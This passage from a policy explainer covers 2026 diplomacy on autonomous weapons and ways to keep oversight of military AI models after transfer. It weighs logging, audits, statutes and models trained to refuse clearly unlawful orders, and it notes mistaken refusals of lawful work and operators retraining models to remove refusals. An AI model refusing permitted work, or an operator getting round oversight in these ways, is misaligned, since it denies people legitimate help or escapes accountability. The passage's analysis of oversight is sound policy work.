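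The strongest argument for Russia's position is that the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, whatever technology guides the weapon. A ban on a whole class of technology could prohibit a defensive system that works faster than a person, or a missile that turns away when it detects a child. It would also not cover a remotely controlled drone whose pilot ignores civilians. But the governments are divided over what counts as human control, and Russia's position leaves that question open, so a state could define the term for itself to cover almost any arrangement.

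China supports developing rules within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but its position may be narrower than it sounds. In a 2022 paper, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which had to have several features at once. One was that nobody could stop the weapon after it started, so the ban would not cover a drone with a working off switch.

**Some states prefer voluntary norms.** The United States opposes binding rules and proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines instead, according to WGCU. In 2023 it launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 states endorsed. Voluntary norms can cover testing, staff training and decision-support systems, which a treaty on autonomous weapons might leave out. States can agree on them sooner and revise them as models change, and a government may describe its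 practices more openly if it does not fear creating new legal obligations.

A state can abandon voluntary norms when it finds them inconvenient, as it might in a war, and the major powers may not take part at all. At the February 2026 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the joint declaration, and the United States and China did not, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The signatories endorsed 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons, thorough testing, and sharing information about national oversight where security allows.

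By late February, endorsements of the Spanish document had risen to 40, compared with more than 60 for the one from the 2024 summit in Seoul and more than 50 for the one from The Hague in 2023. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that the Spanish document was the first that neither China nor the United States supported. China's representative still promised practical cooperation with other countries, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. It is unclear whether there will be another summit.

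### The UN votes

General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, but the votes give a rough measure of support. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes first, and the full Assembly usually follows in December.

| Subject | Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous weapons** | First Committee, 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |
| **Autonomous weapons** | Full Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
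| **AI in the military domain** | First Committee, 6 November 2025 | 166 | 5 | 5 |
| **AI in nuclear command systems** | First Committee, 6 November 2025 | 115 | 8 | 44 |

The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against the 2026 resolution. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) gives the October 2026 figures, and *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025) gives those for the December 2025 vote.

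Support in the First Committee has changed little, with 161 votes in 2024 (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024) and 156 in 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, 2025), but the demands have become stronger. The 2025 resolution asked states to finish the expert group's work "with a view to future negotiations". The 2026 resolution called on them to "advance to negotiations" and won seven more votes.

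The 163 states do not all want the same treaty. The 2026 text called for "an instrument", which could mean a treaty or a set of guidelines.

U.S. and Russian opposition extends beyond autonomous weapons. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that both countries rejected the other two resolutions, one on military AI in general and one on nuclear command. The general resolution proposed only three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026, as the Netherlands explained in United Nations proceedings.

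The nuclear resolution demands that people keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). A government can vote against the resolution without rejecting this principle. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping had agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

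### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW's review conference, held every five years, met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what should follow the expert group's work. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC also wanted binding rules. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua reported that Ukraine wanted them too, or was at least willing to accept them, even though it was fighting a war in which drones were central.

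In the closed-door talks, supporters of a treaty gave up most of what they had asked for. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a draft on Friday called for a "framework protocol", which later became an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, delegates considered a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions, and both had been removed by 3:30 a.m.

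States at the UN talks agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years. Experts may recommend making the instrument a binding protocol, but any party could block that. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said the work would clarify which weapons states could ban and which they could only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

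Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Løvold, who writes for an organisation that favours a treaty, thinks states that want one must now seek it elsewhere. The new mandate goes further than the previous one, which covered only "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). But the agreement does not commit any state to binding limits, and it is hard to see why Russia or the United States would give up its veto in 2028.

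States that favour a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW. Governments disappointed by CCW talks on landmines did this in the 1990s and produced the Ottawa Convention. The United States never joined, but over time it stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpile, WGCU notes. A treaty on autonomous weapons might influence countries outside it in the same way, but it would bind the countries with the most advanced models only if they joined.

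Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might change little about how armed forces use Claude or ChatGPT today. It would probably not cover a model that suggests 1,000 targets to officers who approve each one, even if the officers looked at each target only briefly.

### Why verification is hard

An arms control treaty works best when each side can check what the other has built. But an inspector might not be able to tell from a drone's hardware whether it needs human approval to attack. With the same camera, radio, small computer and explosive charge, a drone that finds a lorry could either send a picture to an operator and wait for approval, or attack without asking. The owner could switch between these modes with a software update after the inspector had left.

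Inspecting the software would help, but a government would be reluctant to show a rival how its weapons choose targets. The government could also install different software after the inspection. Records of each attack might show whether a person had approved it, but the armed force under suspicion would hold those records.

Watching the weapon in battle might not show whether a person chose its targets either. If a drone hits a lorry after jamming has cut its radio link, the drone's software may have selected the lorry, or an operator may have done so shortly before the link failed. If 30 drones hit 30 targets within two seconds, one person could hardly have approved each strike in that time, but someone might have approved the whole list an hour earlier.

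Imperfect verification can still be useful. In the earlier example of two states deciding whether to arm, restraint was the better choice only if a state was more than two-thirds confident that its rival was also holding back. Suppose a state is 60% confident and sends inspectors, who never accuse an honest rival but catch a cheating rival half the time. If they find nothing, the state's confidence rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 75%, which is enough for restraint. With the same initial confidence, inspections that caught a cheating rival just over a quarter of the time would be enough. An inspection that could examine only the hardware might never catch a cheating rival, in which case confidence would stay at 60%.

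Some treaties work without inspections. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system, and there is little evidence that armies have used the weapons it bans. But those lasers offered armies little advantage over ordinary weapons. A drone that keeps attacking when the enemy jams its radio is far more useful, so armies would be more tempted to violate a ban on it.

Some possible treaty rules would be easier to check than a requirement for human approval. Outsiders could see the difference between a gun fixed to a ship to shoot down missiles and a small drone built to hunt people. They could also sometimes tell whether a weapon had stayed within a permitted area or time limit.

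## What could preserve oversight when a model changes hands?

A treaty on autonomous weapons is at least two years away, and it would probably leave out models that recommend targets to officers. One country, or even one company, could adopt other checks sooner. Four questions help to compare them: who would have the power to see or stop a use of the model, whether they would keep that power on a classified network, whether anyone could detect a breach, and what the armed force would lose.

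Two hypothetical cases are useful for testing ways to preserve oversight. In one, an analyst uses a model to build files on thousands of Americans who attended protests. In the other, an aircraft bombs a clinic because a targeting system listed it as a warehouse.

### Logs that the operator keeps

After a transfer, the operator and its contractors hold the prompts, the answers and any record of who approved what. Congress could require them to keep this evidence and show it to someone else. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would require records of "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" detailed enough for a review after a strike. It would also make a named commander accountable for each engagement, however much AI contributed. With such records, investigators of the attack on the clinic could see which source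 identified the building as a warehouse, what the model added and who approved the strike.

The rule covers weapon systems that use AI to recommend or prioritise targets. Pentagon lawyers could argue that Maven is planning software, not a weapon system. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would make that argument harder, because its list of high-consequence uses includes "intelligence support to lethal targeting". The analyst's files would fall outside Schiff's record-keeping rule because they involve no weapon. An earlier bill, the *AWARE Act of 2024* (AGORA, 2024), proposed a ledger of every Pentagon use of certain AI systems, but an entry reading "intelligence analysis" would not reveal the files either.

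Logging still works on a classified network because the logs never have to leave it. However, the organisation under investigation keeps the logs and could alter them. Engineers can make tampering detectable by giving each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it, so that changing an old record changes every later code. If a headquarters sends its latest code to an inspector each evening, it cannot rewrite last week's log without the inspector being able to tell. This method does not detect events that were never logged.

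An inspector can find breaches by reading a random sample of requests. Suppose a headquarters sends a model 10,000 requests a month, 20 of which break the rules. An inspector who reads 500 at random has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one of the 20. If the inspector recognises only half of the breaches they read, the chance of catching one falls to about 40%. Recognising breaches is the harder part, because a request often does not show its purpose. The inspector would need to see the data behind the request and be free to question the analyst who made it.

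Schiff's bill would require that Pentagon staff with the right clearance be able to audit systems, so the department would be checking itself. The Pentagon's inspector general is more independent, but federal law lets the defense secretary block an investigation into sensitive operations or intelligence on national security grounds. Congress must then receive an explanation. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general.

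Congressional committees can see secret material and cut a programme's funding, though their small staffs mostly learn only what they know to ask for. Courts act only when someone brings a case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that people who feared government surveillance could not sue, because they could not show that the government had watched them or was certain to do so. The protesters in the analyst's files would face the same obstacle, since the proof would be in a secret log. Having an inspector general sample the logs and report to the committees seems the most practical arrangement, provided the secretary cannot withhold the sample.

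Congress is also considering ways to collect reports of AI mistakes from across the department. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence policy bill includes a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The House version would track incidents and vulnerabilities from development through to operation (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). Reports of near misses are especially useful. If three headquarters each notice, just in time, that a model has mistaken a clinic for a warehouse, a fourth could learn of the problem from a shared record, though officers will report near misses only if doing so does not damage their careers.

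Record-keeping would slow the military only a little, because software can log decisions while people work. Secrecy is the greater problem. An archive that documents how American forces choose targets would be valuable to any foreign spy, and each additional reader adds some risk of a leak.

### Outside evaluators and the developer's engineers

Logs record what people asked a model to do, but they may not show whether the model has become unreliable. Outside evaluators with security clearances could test the installed copy with the prompts, documents and tools that staff use. The Government Accountability Office comes closest to this, since its auditors work for Congress and can examine classified programmes. However, the office surveyed officials for its review of ten military AI projects, which is very different from running thousands of test questions on a targeting system.

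Both main Senate bills leave the reviewing to Pentagon officials. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on 8 June, would make the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for verifying systems. Emil Michael held that post during the dispute with Anthropic. Schiff's bill would require three senior officials to agree, which makes it harder for one enthusiastic official to approve a system alone.

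Coons and Reed would also require the operational test office to check that every covered system works against an adversary who adapts. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. After a cut that large, the office might not have enough staff to do the required tests.

On 3 December 2026, the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety, and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditor could examine a model before delivery. To keep examining it on a classified network, the auditor would need the Pentagon's permission, which the Pentagon could withdraw after an unwelcome finding. A fixed term and funding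 from Congress would protect evaluators better.

Evaluators are also better at finding faults in a model than at catching users who break the rules. They might discover that a model is willing to build files on protesters, but not that an analyst has asked it to. Evaluations take time, too. A two-week evaluation would use nearly half of the 30 days that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth allows for deploying a new model, although the military could start low-risk uses in the meantime.

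An engineer from the developer who works beside military staff, as OpenAI has planned, has a better chance of learning what the model's answers are used for. The engineer would still have little power, because they need a clearance to stay in the building and their employer wants the next contract. An engineer who came across the protest files would also need a lawful way to report them. Federal law protects employees of defence contractors who report violations to an inspector general or a member of Congress. An agreement made outside the ordinary purchasing rules should repeat that protection and name the official who is cleared to hear a classified complaint.

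The military would lose little, because such engineers would give it technical help. Officers may still dislike having a supplier's employee observe an operation. The Pentagon treated a single question from an Anthropic executive as a warning sign, and an engineer on site could ask questions every day.

### Limits written into statute

A statute can bind the Pentagon whichever company supplies the model, and a new chief executive at that company cannot drop it. *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026) connects the senators' bill to the Anthropic dispute, describing it as following attempts to "blacklist" companies that insisted on safeguards. In a summary of the bill, Coons and Reed (2026) also accept much of the Pentagon's argument, warning that slow adoption could give China and Russia a military advantage.

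Their bill makes it policy to "maximize uses" of AI, under continuous human oversight. It prohibits the defense secretary from using AI for three things: deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, monitoring people in the United States without a warrant, and applying lethal force with autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". That last phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, which never defined it. The bill defines two levels of human judgment, but by how dangerous a failure would be rather than by what a person must do, so the drone that attacks unless somebody objects within a minute might still be legal.

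The surveillance ban applies "regardless of the origin of the data used", which seems to cover data the government has bought. But it exempts activities that comply with "applicable provisions of law". If buying and combining the data is already lawful, Pentagon lawyers could argue the exemption covers the protest files. Schiff's tighter bill would prohibit using AI to track anyone's location in the United States, including with data from brokers, unless a court order, the Constitution or federal law provides for it.

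The bills also differ over new versions of a model. Under the Coons and Reed bill, a verification lasts three years and extends to any "substantially similar variant". A developer that releases a model every three months would produce 12 in that time, and the Pentagon could call each one similar to the last. Schiff's bill would require a new review whenever the algorithms, mission, environment or targets differ materially from those in the approved system.

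Coons and Reed would let the under secretary waive an updated legal review during a conflict. The review rules would not apply to cyber tools that officials reasonably judge non-lethal, or to supervised weapons that select and attack equipment, such as incoming missiles, to stop a sudden or massed attack. A weapon without continuous human monitoring could also be exempted if the secretary found it safer than supervised alternatives and no defence committee objected within 30 days. Such an objection might not be binding, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber of Congress cannot veto an executive decision by itself, and a president could argue that a committee cannot either.

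Schiff's bill would put the military at a greater disadvantage. Under the bill, a drone that lost its radio link could not choose a target that no person had selected beforehand. This rule would prevent some mistakes, but an enemy with a good jammer could exploit it to protect its forces. The rule would be comparatively easy to test, because evaluators could cut the link on a firing range and see what the drone does.

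The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the Coons–Reed text into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law. The draft adds requirements for human intervention, manual control and records of target selection, and prohibits AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It omits Gillibrand's ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons. The committee also adopted parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. Kelly's bill has a softer rule on human intervention. It would let operators intervene "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design", so a contractor could design a weapon that leaves no time to intervene and then say that intervention was impractical.

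None of this was law at the start of December 2026. The committee approved its draft by 18 votes to 9, but on 14 July the full Senate fell short of the 60 votes it needed to begin debate. The House passed its own version on 22 July. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), committee staff were negotiating a compromise in November, and both bills expire if Congress has not finished by 3 January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that on 1 December lawmakers were still trying to add controls on chip exports.

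If the bills expire, Democrats will write the next ones. They won both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee. They would still need the president's signature, because they don't have the two-thirds majority in each chamber needed to override a veto.

Even a clear statute would need one of the other checks. The ban on surveillance would apply on a classified network, but someone would still have to find the analyst's files.

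### Common terms among suppliers

If developers all insisted on the same few limits, the Pentagon could not escape them by changing suppliers, which would solve the problem in the two-developer game. But the more suppliers there are, the less likely it is that all of them will keep to the limits. If each of the eight companies on the Pentagon's classified networks had a 90% chance of keeping to a shared limit, independently of the others, the chance that all eight would do so would be only 43%.

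A private pact could also be illegal. American competition law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. In 1978 it struck down a professional rule that barred engineers from bidding competitively, though the engineers had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. A pact on uses of AI would not concern prices, so a court might weigh its benefits against its harms, but a company's lawyers would hesitate to rely on that.

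Developers can lawfully ask Congress together for a rule that binds all of them. Congress could also exempt certain cooperation from competition law. Schiff and Jim Banks, a Republican, filed a U.S. Senate amendment on collaboration over AI security risks. It begins by defining the antitrust laws, but it addresses security threats, not the terms on which companies sell to armed forces.

The Pentagon could also undermine a lawful pact by turning to a company outside it, running an open-weight model or threatening one member with a supply chain designation. Four technology trade associations described the effect of such a threat in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). Contractors had spent weeks working out whether they had to rebuild products that used Claude, and the associations warned that companies would "rationally recalculate"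 whether selling to the government was worth the risk. That could reduce the Pentagon's choice of suppliers and leave it with the companies most willing to accept its terms.

The White House accord shows that the government can get competitors to accept a common standard when it wants one, but the accord does not cover military use. A coalition of suppliers would also need a way to learn whether the Pentagon had broken their terms, and acting together would not help eight companies detect a violation if none of them could see the logs.

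### Models that refuse unlawful orders

Trained refusals stay with a model when it moves onto a closed network, so a developer could use them more narrowly, to stop illegal actions rather than to enforce its own policy. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI agents should follow the law and refuse illegal actions, even when these would serve the people instructing them. Their argument, as *The Law-Following AI Framework* explains, starts from the law on human agents, such as employees. An employee who commits fraud on a manager's orders remains responsible for it, partly so that employers cannot profit by having others break the law for them. An AI agent with no duty to follow the law would let its user get around that rule.

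The argument matters more in an army, because a government that wants to do something terrible has always needed many people to help. In 1968 Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, landed between American soldiers and Vietnamese villagers at My Lai, and his reports helped to stop the massacre. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead Chinese troops against protesters in Beijing. Xu went to prison and the army attacked without him. Refusal does not always work, but a ruler has to worry that soldiers will refuse.

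An obedient model could replace the people who might refuse an unlawful order. Suppose each person involved in an unlawful operation has a one in 1,000 chance of refusing or reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is about 86% with 2,000 people and 2% with 20. Those were roughly the sizes of the US Army's targeting cells in the 2003 Iraq war and in its exercises with Maven. The Army made that change for speed, but it also left fewer people in a position to object. A model that refused clearly unlawful orders would restore part of the check those people provided.

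Real soldiers influence one another, and many have obeyed criminal orders, so the example may overstate how much protection a large staff gives. A model might be more dependable than frightened 19-year-olds. But all its copies would share any blind spot, so if one failed to recognise a crime because of it, the others would too.

The hardest objection concerns who interprets the law. If the developer decides what counts as unlawful, it gains nearly the veto the Pentagon objects to. If the Pentagon's lawyers decide, the model will help with anything they approve, and government lawyers have approved illegal acts before. In 2002 the Justice Department secretly advised that brutal interrogation methods were lawful, and later withdrew the advice. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that many laws depend on a person's intent, which is hard to apply to a machine, and that laws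 written for people may not suit systems that act much faster and at far greater scale.

The rule for soldiers offers a partial answer. They must refuse an order that is obviously criminal, such as an order to shoot prisoners, but they risk punishment if they disobey one that they only think might be illegal. Congress could require the same standard of models and have a public body write the test cases. A model would then refuse to help kill prisoners, but leave a commander and a lawyer to decide whether three civilian deaths are excessive. The case of the analyst's protest files would probably not be obviously criminal enough for the model to refuse. The law should also help a supplier deal with the D.C. Circuit's ruling, since it is hard to call training a supply chain risk when Congress has ordered it.

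A model can also misjudge which requests are lawful in combat. Suppose one request in 100,000 is clearly unlawful, and the model refuses all of those but also refuses one lawful request in 1,000. About 99% of its refusals would be mistakes, and officers would soon learn to ignore them. Enemies could cause more mistaken refusals by painting a red cross on a missile launcher.

The military would lose less if a model's refusal were not final. A second officer could override it by giving a name and a reason, which the system could log and send to the inspector general. Models used for missile defence and other tasks that allow only seconds to act could operate without refusals. Requiring a second officer would not stop a headquarters where everyone was complicit, but two people would have to put their names to the decision. Schiff's bill seems to reflect the same concern for human judgment, since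 it allows but does not require testers to check whether operators have time to reject a recommendation.

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it reckless to wait for a solution. Developers could start by having their models refuse obviously criminal requests, and measure how often the models refuse lawful ones by mistake. An operator with the weights could still train the model to stop refusing, so this proposal also depends on someone testing the copy in use.

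### Leaving control to the state, or declining the work

Some people oppose dividing control between the developer and the state. An aircraft maker does not keep an off switch for the jets it sells, and a state that gave one to a software company would create a target for hackers and a vulnerability in wartime. Divided control also makes it easier for everyone to blame someone else for what happened at the clinic. On this view, a government that answers to voters should have complete command of its weapons and complete responsibility for them.

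This is a good argument against a developer's off switch, but it does not settle which part of the state should have control. Congress, the courts and inspectors general are as much a part of the state as the Pentagon is, so statutory limits and independent access to logs are compatible with full state control. The argument becomes dangerous when "the state" means only the department that wants to use the model, because a secret mistake would then become known only if that department admitted it.

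Other people think developers should refuse military work. They can argue that a company that cannot see what its model does in war cannot take responsibility for it, and that a few contractual limits may falsely reassure the public. Refusing would also keep the company's best engineers away from weapons work.

A common argument against refusing is that a less careful company will supply the model instead. Events in 2026 partly support this: the Pentagon quickly found other suppliers after Anthropic held to its limits, and Google reportedly accepted weaker limits. But a replacement takes time and may not work as well, and the same argument would excuse almost anything a competitor is willing to do. Anthropic's refusal of two uses also helped bring about the Coons–Reed bill, which could bind the Pentagon whichever company supplies it. But a company that refuses all military work withholds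 help with missile warnings and medical supplies, where its model might save lives at little risk.

The table compares the proposals, assuming that Congress or the parties adopt them in a reasonably strong form.

| | Who would hold the power? | Would it survive on a classified network? | Could anyone detect a breach? | What would the military lose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator-held logs** | Inspectors general and committees; courts in some cases | Yes | Often, if the records are complete and inspectors can question staff | Some secrecy; little speed |
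| **Cleared outside evaluators** | Evaluators, as long as they keep their access | Yes, with the Pentagon's permission | They find faults more easily than misuse | Days or weeks before a new use |
| **Developer's engineers on site** | Mostly the operator; engineers can report | Yes, while their clearances last | Sometimes, by seeing what answers are for | Some privacy from the supplier |
| **Limits in statute** | Congress, which relies on others to find breaches | Yes | Only with logs, inspectors or whistleblowers | The prohibited uses, and some time for reviews |
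| **Common supplier terms** | Suppliers, if they hold together | On paper | Rarely | The prohibited uses, unless another supplier offers them |
| **Law-following models** | Whoever defines "clearly unlawful" and trains the model | Yes, unless the operator retrains it | The model may catch obvious crimes; a log records overrides | Time lost to mistaken refusals |
| **Control wholly with the state** | The Pentagon, and other branches if they have access | Yes | Only as well as the state's own checks work | Nothing |
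| **Developers decline the work** | Each developer, before any transfer | No model to oversee, unless its weights are public | Not applicable | That developer's models, until it finds a replacement |
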